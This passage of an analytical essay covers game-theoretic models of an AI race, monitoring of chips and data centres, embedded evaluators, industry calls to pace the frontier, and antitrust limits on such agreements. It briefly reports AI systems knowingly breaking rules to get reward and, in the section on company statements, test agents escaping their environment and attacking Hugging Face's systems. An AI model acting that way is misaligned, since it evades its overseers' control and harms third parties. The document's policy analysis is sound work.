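| The same as the first, but $\sigma=0.2$ | below 0.76 | Trust, 0.76 to 2.16 | above 2.16 |
| The same as the first, but one state leads by 0.2 | below 1.35 | Subversion, 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

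A smaller prize and a more uncertain race both make pausing easier. The paper describes $\sigma$ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its formulas somebody always builds it, and a higher $\sigma$ only makes the winner harder to predict. The model therefore supports the narrower claim that states have less reason to sprint when sprinting is less likely to decide who wins.

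In the first row, pausing becomes the better reply to a racing rival only once $C$ passes 8.86, compared with 2.83 in the invented example. The threshold is higher because in the formulas only the winner's recklessness can cause a disaster, while in the invented example a second reckless project adds a second chance of disaster. Under the formulas, if your rival is racing and will probably win, the danger is nearly the same whether you race or not, so you may as well try to win. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser of a real race might go on to build its own system, and they list this among the things a later model should include. A government has a stronger reason to hold back alone if dangerous projects add to each other's risk, and a stronger reason to copy a racing rival if the first success ends the race.

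### Where the 15 per cent comes from

The analysis above uses a 15 per cent chance that a racer causes a disaster, which Roussel and colleagues chose as a reasonable figure within the range of survey estimates. The typical forecast is about a 5 per cent chance of human extinction from AI. In a poll of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes that severe. Respondents to an older survey put the combined chance of a bad or extremely bad result at 31 per cent.

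The model depends on the difference between a state that races and one that pauses, but these surveys all covered AI in general. The model also treats a pause as perfectly safe, although nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe yet.

The risk figure matters a great deal. In the invented example, lowering each racer's risk to 5 per cent moves the range for a trust dilemma from 2.33–2.83 up to 9–9.5, and raising it to 30 per cent moves the range down to 0.67–1.17. Two governments that value winning and fear disaster equally may therefore act differently, one racing while the other pauses, just because they trust different experts. In the paper's own model, the 15 per cent also sets how much speed a racer gains, so changing the danger of racing also changes its reward.

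The paper shows that self-interested states *could* choose a moratorium, which is a weaker claim than its title might suggest. Its authors think the range of conditions in which states would do so is currently limited. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the work by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question. Even so, the paper undermines the common claim that racing is a state's best choice whatever its rival does.

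### What the winner would get

Most arguments for racing assume that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept this assumption for the sake of argument and try to show that it counts against racing. If superintelligence could defeat any army and disarm any nuclear power, then a rival who saw it coming would have good reason to attack the data centres first. Losing control of such a system would be as dangerous as facing an enemy who had it. And whoever controlled it could overpower their own country's courts and parliament. To win, a state would have to avoid all three dangers.

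It could avoid the risk of war in only three ways, they argue. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing either. It might keep the project secret, but a project of that size is hard to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, which means a close race with no time to spare for safety. If spies can steal the work, the lead disappears, and if they can't, its rivals have more reason to attack.

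Katzke and Futerman therefore give each side a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, neither side wants to race unless the other does. But they also explain how a sensible government might race anyway. Suppose American leaders believe they have a 90 per cent chance of controlling superintelligence if they race, and that if they hold back there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds it, which they consider as bad as losing control. They prefer a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome to a 20 per cent chance, so they race, even though losing control would kill everyone. If inspections cut the chance that China builds it to below 10 per cent, the same leaders would hold back.

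Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning brings dominance. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the most competent humans at all mental work.) Perhaps a state must be fifteen steps ahead to dominate, and a lead of one step is worth little. They cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of weapons, which factories still have to make. Leads may also be hard to keep. AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where level five can withstand the best-resourced spies. A lead gained very quickly, through AI systems that improve their successors, would carry the greatest risk that no human stayed in charge of the winner's systems.

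They trace the effect of these doubts through four payoff tables. The first is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 2 if both race and 3 if both pause, while a side that races alone gets 4 and one that pauses alone gets 0. The dangers of a race lower the payoff for both racing to 1, and the doubts about dominance lower the payoff for racing alone to 3. The benefits of cooperation then raise the payoff for both pausing to 5, which produces a trust dilemma.

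After the third table, the paper says that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but racing is still at least as good as pausing whatever the rival does. It earns 3 against 3 if the rival pauses and 1 against 0 if the rival races. The game becomes a trust dilemma only in the final step, which raises the value of mutual restraint to 5. Because 5 is more than even the original 4 for racing alone, this step would produce a trust dilemma without the paper's doubts about dominance. Those doubts are better supported than the estimate of what states would gain if cooperation worked, but the conclusion depends on the estimate. The paper acknowledges that its numbers illustrate the argument and are not evidence for it.

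They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no state faces that situation, because a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too. At the time, they saw little sign that a race had begun, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved freely between countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still think that China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence. In a trust dilemma, knowing this would give an American president a strong reason not to race.

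### Leaders who do not believe in the danger

Governments act on the risk they perceive, which may be small. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no experience of it. They see one benefit in this, since a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence won't start a war to prevent it. But it won't sign a treaty to prevent it either. In the invented example, a government that put each racer's risk at 1 per cent would race unless it thought a disaster was at least 49 times as bad as winning was good. One such government is enough to break a mutual pause, even if the other is very worried about the risk.

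Roussel and colleagues reply that the perceived danger is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls and government action. Their best example of action in the United States is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, and Trump has since said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Public concern may be rising, but this record doesn't show that the leaders who would have to sign an agreement share it. Rendall and colleagues point to AI systems that have knowingly broken rules to get a reward, and such incidents may persuade politicians faster than surveys.

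Leaders might also believe in the danger but value winning differently from their citizens. Voters would lose if winning led to the collapse of democratic government, whereas the few people who would control the winning system might welcome it. Katzke and Futerman count this collapse among the dangers that should make a state hold back, but it is a reason for restraint only if the people deciding for the state would also lose by it.

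### More than two players

Two-player models fit the United States and China well enough, since they have most of the computing power and talent, but companies and other governments are also competing. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, each additional team increases the danger, with one exception. If each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters more than risk-taking, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

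In the invented example, a mutual pause is harder to sustain with more players. If five equal rivals all pause, each wins only a fifth of the time, so breaking ranks is more tempting, and the pause is stable only if $C$ is above 4.33 instead of 2.33. But if $C$ is above 5.67, nobody gains by being the only one to race, no matter how many rivals there are. So if governments think a disaster is bad enough, having many rivals doesn't by itself make an agreement impossible, though each extra member is one more that the others have to trust.

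*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions, held between 2020 and 2024, of a role-playing game in which four or more players act as governments and technology companies. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, which contradicts the assumption of a single winner. Players also agreed to slow down, but found the agreements hard to trust, and deception was common. The losing side often turned to military force to stop the winner from using its system. The paper relies on the recollections of three people who ran the game, which they designed partly to raise awareness of AI's dangers, and the players were not national leaders. The sessions are therefore weak evidence about how often real agreements would fail, but they suggest that agreements fail more from suspicion than from ignorance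 of the risk.

### The laggard's temptation

The most practical objection to pausing is that whoever is behind gains when the leader stops. The fourth row of the table shows this. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time if both states make the same choice. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 per cent. For any $C$ between 1.35 and 3.56, the laggard will race if the leader pauses.

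But in that range the leader does better to pause even though the laggard won't, because it is still more likely to win and racing would add a 15 per cent risk of disaster to most of its victories. A leader who races for fear of being overtaken must either have a smaller lead than this or fear disaster less. Rivals who can watch each other and respond over time may also be able to deter this kind of cheating, but a model in which each side chooses only once cannot represent that.

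The leader can also make the laggard's gamble less attractive by narrowing the gap between winning and losing. If the loser of the race could count on half of what the winner gets, so that $W$ is 0.5, the laggard in the same example would stop racing once $C$ passed 1.28 instead of 3.56. Such a promise is hard to make believable before anyone has won. The three facilitators of the role-playing sessions came to a similar view from watching people play. They now think an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments is critical to a good outcome, and with one in place they find the idea of China winning easier to accept.

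## How rivals can hold back when they can see each other

The two bakers will face the same choice again next Sunday, which changes what each can gain by cheating. Suppose a Sunday is worth £50 to each baker if both close and £10 to each if both open. If only one opens, that baker makes £70 and the other gets nothing. If they faced this choice only once, it would be a prisoner's dilemma and both would open. Because the choice repeats, each can promise to close for as long as the other does, and to open every week once the other has opened. A baker who cheats then gains £20 once and loses £40 every week afterwards.

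Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. The threat is believable because once a baker expects her rival to open, she does best to open too. It is weaker the longer a breach can stay secret. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each week that a supermarket arrives and ends the bakers' Sunday trade for good. A baker who could sell from her back door for ten Sundays before her rival noticed would still do better to keep her promise, but with eleven she would do better to cheat.

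Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each baker expects the other to open every week, opening every week is stable too, and game theory does not predict which of the two patterns they will settle on.

AI companies can also respond to each other over time. But a company that cheats may build a lasting lead, and the race may end in a disaster after which nobody can retaliate.

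### A race against a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race with both of these features. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called that month for the industry to pace itself, and the economists asked when firms that care only about profit would do so without government intervention.

In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing at full speed), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, and it advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. There is no danger until the more advanced firm passes the threshold, after which there is a continuing risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Racing raises a firm's own profit at a rate $\alpha$ and lowers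 its rival's at a smaller rate $\beta$. Each firm discounts future profit at a rate $r$.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans. Under the racing plan, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing plan, if the firms are level, they advance to the threshold and then move at its speed. If one is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader picks the best moment to slow down and let it catch up.

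For an example, suppose that $\alpha-\beta$ is 0.10, so profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race. The discount rate is 0.15, and $g$ is 0.5, so safety advances at half the firms' top speed. The risk past the threshold is the same every year, however far past it the leader goes. If both firms pace from the threshold, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year with no risk, and each firm is worth

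$$\frac{1}{0.15-0.05}=10$$

times its current yearly profit. If both race, each is worth $1/(0.05+\text{risk})$. That is 14.3 when the yearly risk is 2 per cent and 7.7 when it is 8 per cent. The two plans are worth the same at 5 per cent.

This comparison of payoffs shows which outcome the firms would choose if they could choose together, but not whether either would stick to it. To find that out, we need the paper's cut-offs, which depend on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately, so we set $\alpha$ to 0.20 and $\beta$ to 0.10. A plan is stable here if neither firm could gain by departing from it at any position in the race.

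| Yearly risk past the threshold | In the example | Stable plans |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 5% | Racing only |
| Between the two cut-offs | 5% to 10% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Above 10% | Pacing only |

The lower cut-off is the break-even point, since firms that earn more by racing together will not pace. The upper cut-off is the yearly risk above which a leader would slow down even if its rival were certain to race. A leader that keeps to the threshold for a year avoids one year of risk but ends up half a unit of capability behind where it would have been, which lowers its profit by about 10 per cent from then on. Slowing down alone is therefore worth it only if the yearly risk is above 10 per cent. Slowing down together lowers profit by only 5 per cent, because the rival also falls half a unit short.

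When the risk is 8 per cent, the firms face the trust dilemma again. Both would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. The range of risk in which this occurs is $(1-g)\beta$ wide, so it grows with the damage that one firm's progress does to the other's profits. If AI companies mostly took customers from each other, they could stay trapped in a race at levels of risk where companies in separate markets would slow down.

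### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety progress favours pacing, because a firm gives up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cut-offs fall to 2 and 4 per cent, and pacing becomes possible at a risk of 3 per cent, where only racing was possible before. Funding safety research can therefore make rivals more willing to pace, as well as making AI safer directly. But when risk rises steadily with distance past the threshold, racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

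Higher risk also favours pacing. So does patience if the risk grows as firms get further in the race, because patient firms give more weight to later dangers. In the example, the risk is constant, so patience doesn't affect the cut-offs.

Firms that start too far past the threshold may not pace at all. Their existing systems keep creating risk during a pause, so firms that stop lose growth and still bear that risk until safety catches up. With an 8 per cent risk, the formulas imply that two evenly matched firms would wait only if safety could catch up within about 2.3 years. If it needed longer, they would keep racing, even though both would have paced had they started at the threshold. Anyone who thinks today's AI is already far ahead of what people can make safe should find this the most discouraging part of the model.

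The model's results are more encouraging for leaders who try slowing down first. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a slightly more capable firm keeps to the threshold while its rival catches up. If the rival then goes on racing, the leader has to race too, and its attempt is worth 0.3396 times a unit of its initial profit, about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would have had if it had never slowed down. If the rival joins in, the same formulas make the attempt worth about 0.370. The leader should therefore try if it thinks there is more than about one chance in six that the rival will reciprocate. Other numbers would give other odds, but these show that slowing down first need not be a large gamble. Moving first can also help in one-off models. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes one in which a company that convincingly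 commits itself to caution should lead its competitors to slow down.

Firms that are behind may be less cooperative. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people take more risks when they are behind. In each round of its game, a player who develops unsafely does better than one who develops safely, whatever the other player does. Two unsafe players earn 2 points each per round, against 1 each for two safe players. But the danger accumulates over the race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of surviving, so both do better by being safe if the risk of ruin is above about 13 per cent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lagging firm's haste is harmless because only the most advanced firm creates risk. But if haste in a real laboratory means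 skipping safety tests on a system that is already dangerous, it can do harm, and a leader who lets a rival catch up is taking a bigger risk than the model allows for.

### What a rival can hide

The calculations so far assume that each firm can see how capable the other is. But AI companies often finish training a model months before they release it, so Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which a firm's progress becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed lag $L$. A firm that cheats can then race unseen throughout the lag. By the time its rival responds, the cheating firm has built a lead of $(1-g)L$, which it keeps.

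Pacing survives as long as cheating is worth no more than pacing, which is worth 10 in the example. For a yearly risk $\lambda$ between the two cut-offs, the paper's formula for the value of cheating comes to

$$B(L)=\frac{1}{\lambda}-\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}-\frac{1}{\lambda+0.05}\right)e^{-\lambda L}.$$

With no lag, this equals the value of racing together. It rises as the lag gets longer and eventually passes 10.

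| Yearly risk | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.5% | About 1 year |
| 6% | About 2 years |
| 8% | About 8 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

These lags look long because the example's rates are slow. If profits, discounting and risk all moved five times as fast, every lag would be a fifth as long, and the two years in the third row would shrink to about five months. Transparency matters most when the risk is only just high enough to justify restraint, because firms that think the risk is very high can hold back without seeing each other. Racing together remains a possible outcome at every lag, so transparency can make pacing possible but can't guarantee it.

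In an earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping is permanent, as it might be if a company that stopped had to break up its research teams. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, and the argument extends to more than two firms. If firms find out slowly, a firm gains little by stopping, because its rival will carry on for a long time before noticing. Both may then race for ever, which in this model makes a disaster certain. If firms find out quickly enough, they all eventually stop, but each prefers to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. They therefore go further than they would with perfect information, and the shorter the expected delay, the smaller the difference.

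Modest improvements in monitoring might do harm for a time if each firm suspects that its rival may never stop. When this suspicion is strong, both race to disaster. When it is moderate, faster detection at first means a firm loses less by waiting to see what its rival does, and this can destroy an arrangement in which both stop at the same moment. Only when detection becomes faster still can a firm safely stop first, knowing that its rival will soon notice and follow.

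### Counting chips and watching data centres

Rival AI developers could check on each other by monitoring hardware, because training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants work on superintelligence to stop, has drafted a treaty that relies on this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require countries to show that they were not using their chips for banned training.

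MIRI proposes a treaty whose members would move their AI chips into a small number of declared data centres. Inspectors would monitor any training run that used more than $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, and the treaty would ban runs above $10^{24}$. Analysts estimate that OpenAI used about twenty times that upper limit to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the treaty would halt the largest training runs rather than pace them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes its thresholds as best guesses and leaves most of the detail to annexes that are not yet fully written.

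People would keep using existing AI services, so inspectors would need to tell training apart from everyday use. The draft would let them slow the connections between chips, since chips that train a large model together must exchange data constantly, while chips that answer users' questions can work in smaller groups. Inspectors could also check a building's power use, heat and network traffic for signs of training.

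A government might still hide a data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ways to find one, including satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records of specialised equipment, and inspections of suspicious sites. It also suggests that inspectors check building designs for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear plants. None of these methods is reliable alone, but the government would have to evade all of them for as long as the secret project lasted.

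*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that in less than two years, countries could jointly monitor data centre gates to see which chips go in and out. The precedent is START, a nuclear arms treaty under which American and Russian inspectors watched each other's missile factories. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is slightly more cautious, concluding that rules for AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. They would need to install purpose-built monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted, where each could confirm facts about the other's computations without seeing its secrets.

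If these estimates are right, governments could check an agreement on AI as far as it covers large-scale training, despite the usual objection that nobody could. But the estimates describe systems that governments could build, and no government has tried one at scale.

### What chip counts miss

Monitoring works less well as the activity becomes smaller or harder to interpret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns of difficulties in data centres that mix old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds. One of the MIRI researchers behind the treaty proposal acknowledges in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that it is hard to distinguish harmless AI work from dangerous work. Weapons are even harder to monitor, since few armies would let a rival examine the software in their drones. *Verification for International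 AI Governance* predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

Inspectors also cannot count ideas. If researchers find ways to train the same model with less computation, a limit on computation permits more capability every year, which could undermine monitoring. There is already evidence that a company can speed up its progress without an unusual increase in computing power. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, so an inspector counting Anthropic's chips would have missed the acceleration, most of which METR attributed to the company's own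 use of AI.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

People who can look inside a company have a better chance of noticing when it stops holding back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company and track its unreleased models, to shorten the delay in detecting this. They argue that a firm can benefit from committing to openness, because a rival that sees it holding back has less reason to race.

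METR's study of Anthropic gives some idea of what such people could learn. The eleven-week study drew on staff interviews and internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Anthropic had completed training runs for three of these models, the first in July 2026, the second in August and September, and the third in September and October. None was public when METR reported in November, so a rival judging Anthropic by its products would have been several months out of date.

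METR could also form its own view of Anthropic's safety claims. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

But other people could not check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to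 go faster. He also said the study was separate from the embedded evaluators whom Anthropic had promised to admit.

McCandlish's second reason is a good one, since publishing a recipe for faster progress would work against slowing a race. It need not stop evaluators from supporting a pacing agreement, though. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm needs to know how capable its rival's models are, not how the rival made them, and METR was able to publish an estimate of Anthropic's speed. But rivals must trust the evaluator as they would trust an auditor, and METR was working at Anthropic's invitation, with Anthropic holding the right to redact. An agreement between competitors would need evaluators in every company, on terms that no single company could change.

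Governments have made less progress than the companies. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that American and Chinese officials had discussed an emergency system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but that it was not yet operating. They were also planning talks on sharing methods for testing advanced systems. The warning system could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but neither government would learn from it how fast the other was developing AI.

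### Late entrants and other limits

The model has two firms and does not allow a third to join. A newcomer that raced until it caught up and then paced would do no harm, because the pacing plan already allows for a firm in that position. A newcomer that kept going past the threshold would expose everyone to disaster and take customers from the firms that had held back. Those firms would then have to race after it or stop it by other means.

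MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the first article of its proposed treaty, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, forbids members to develop superintelligence or let anyone under their jurisdiction do so. Members need not enforce the ban on outsiders, but they must help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to enforce it. MIRI argues that the agreement could work without every country, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect outsiders' attempts to develop superintelligence and deter them from trying. In a talk, a MIRI researcher discusses enforcement that goes as far as destroying a violator's infrastructure, which could start a war.

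Such a coalition would have to include the countries that matter most to chip production. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. VOA's list of signatories does not include Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, or the Netherlands, where the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines is based. The agreement is meant to secure the members' own supplies, not to slow AI development.

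Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms can see exactly where the safety threshold is. But experts disagree about how safe current systems are, and if a company released a model it believed was safe, a rival that disagreed might think it was cheating. Under a grim trigger, one such misunderstanding would end the cooperation for ever. A real agreement would need a way to settle disputes and a milder response to a first offence, though a milder response would also deter cheating less.

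The assumption that most favors pacing is that a disaster ends both firms' profits. This is true of human extinction, and perhaps of an accident that frightened governments into shutting down the whole industry. It isn't true of every serious harm. A company whose system helped someone black out a foreign city might lose some customers and carry on. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about the damage to everyone else would find pacing easier to sustain. By the same reasoning, firms that expected to survive a disaster would find it harder.

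## Whether companies and governments have managed to slow AI down

The firms that hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's work are hypothetical. Since March 2023, researchers, company heads and governments have repeatedly tried to slow AI development in practice. The results are the most direct test so far of the premise that humanity cannot agree to stop.

An agreement to hold back needs four things to last. Each party must prefer everyone holding back to everyone racing. The parties also need legal permission to agree, and a way to check on each other, such as monitoring data centres. Finally, there must be a penalty for cheating, even if it is only that the others start racing again. The two bakers have all four, as long as no law stops them from agreeing to close.

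### Two public appeals

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Roussel and colleagues report that more than 30,000 people signed it, including Bengio, Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. Many industry leaders disagreed, no leading company agreed to the pause, and Musk launched his own AI company that July. Signers gave up nothing by signing, and nobody could check whether a company had paused or penalise one that hadn't.

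Governments responded, but not with a pause. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration raising concerns about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. Roussel and colleagues call this rapid political action. It was rapid for diplomacy, but the institutes study and test AI systems and cannot make a company train them more slowly.

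The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Wozniak and Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI. Among the appeals, pledges and talks described here, this is the only one whose backers asked governments to stop AI development rather than slow it. No government has adopted the prohibition.

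In the institute's own polling, 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroboration, but that poll dates from May 2023 and asked whether AI threatens humanity's future (61 per cent said it did). They also report that about 60 per cent supported the six-month pause, and that 43 per cent in a 2023 YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction.

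These polls are good evidence that most Americans would accept a slowdown, but weaker evidence that many would vote for one, because agreeing with a pollster, like signing a letter, requires little sacrifice. In November 2024 Americans elected a president whose party platform promised to repeal Biden's order on AI safety. Respondents might also have answered differently if the question had mentioned a rival country carrying on or a medical treatment arriving later.

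### The companies ask for a way to slow down

In July 2026, about 1,337 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, as Jack Clark reported in *Import AI 467*. They included chief scientists and co-founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. They wrote that the world might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make slowing down possible, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

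Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, calls this a giant collective action problem. The signatories were describing their own incentives, so their statement is evidence that people at the leading companies feel unable to stop alone. That belief is also convenient for them, because it excuses each company for carrying on. The signatories' request makes most sense if they think they face a trust dilemma, in which a company may hold back once it sees that a rival has.

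In the same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He cited the attack and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He did not ask for a halt, and promised that "progress will still seem fast".

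According to the law firm Holland & Knight, his plan has three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Then companies in democratic countries would coordinate on standards and limits. They might agree, for example, that a model able to break into software at a certain success rate must pass specified safety tests before anyone develops it further. They could also limit the computing power used in training, the kinds of training run, or the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, governments would extend the arrangement to the rest of the world, including authoritarian countries, with inspections to verify compliance.

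Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expressed support. This was a change from 2023, when the industry mostly rejected a pause. Amodei said the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. But as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan. Altman promised to admit evaluators, which each company can do without the others, and Musk backed no specific policy.

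Some critics doubted Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race, is preparing to go public, and boasts of a potential $30 trillion market. Such a company gains if all the competitors agree to keep their current places in the race. Karpf does not think the race is inevitable. He thinks regulation can change what companies find profitable, and that the industry should not police itself.

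His suspicion is reasonable, but hard to confirm from the proposal alone. In the race models above, a leader often has the most reason to slow down because its lead gives it room to, so a frightened leader and a greedy one might publish the same essay. We could learn more from what they are willing to give up. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman told *Fortune* that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to sell shares to the public that year, given the concerns about safety. This may not have been much of a sacrifice, since the company's finance chief had already told staff that a sale might come as early as 2027, according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Anthropic was still planning its own sale in November.

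### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs hope to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. As evidence, they cite the public replies to Amodei and the July statement in which company employees asked the government for help.

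The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption from the law. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies determine how safe it is. Both sides say they fear the technology, but they disagree about who may restrain it.

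Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without asking about their effects. These include price fixing and agreements between competitors that do nothing except restrict their output.

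Even two bakers who agree to close on Sundays could be breaking competition law. In 1989 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, ruled that car dealers around Detroit had acted illegally by agreeing to close their showrooms on Saturdays and some weekday evenings.

Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to develop AI more slowly could count as a restriction on output, and that if a court saw it as nothing more than that, a safety justification would probably not save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Companies would be legally safer if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable, and an existing law on joint research partly protects such projects, but this kind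 of agreement would not slow AI development.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption to the most powerful companies in history, because they could use it to collude.

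Most of the antitrust specialists who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal antitrust exemption. One said that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Many would welcome official guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge their plan. At least one would accept an exemption. Another preferred regulation, arguing that AI developers had already shown that their incentives do not protect the public.

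Guidance could clarify that companies may share safety tests or agree on standards for evaluators. It probably could not legalise an agreement on speed if the 1978 ruling applies, and one of the specialists thinks that ruling may stop the authorities from weighing safety against competition at all. Congress could remove the obstacle with an exemption or with a law that set the same limits for every company. Under such a law, the companies would not need an agreement with each other. The Sherman Act therefore hinders private deals between companies but does not stop governments from slowing AI. It also gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, because a precise promise to rivals carries more legal risk, though it is also more useful as an agreement.

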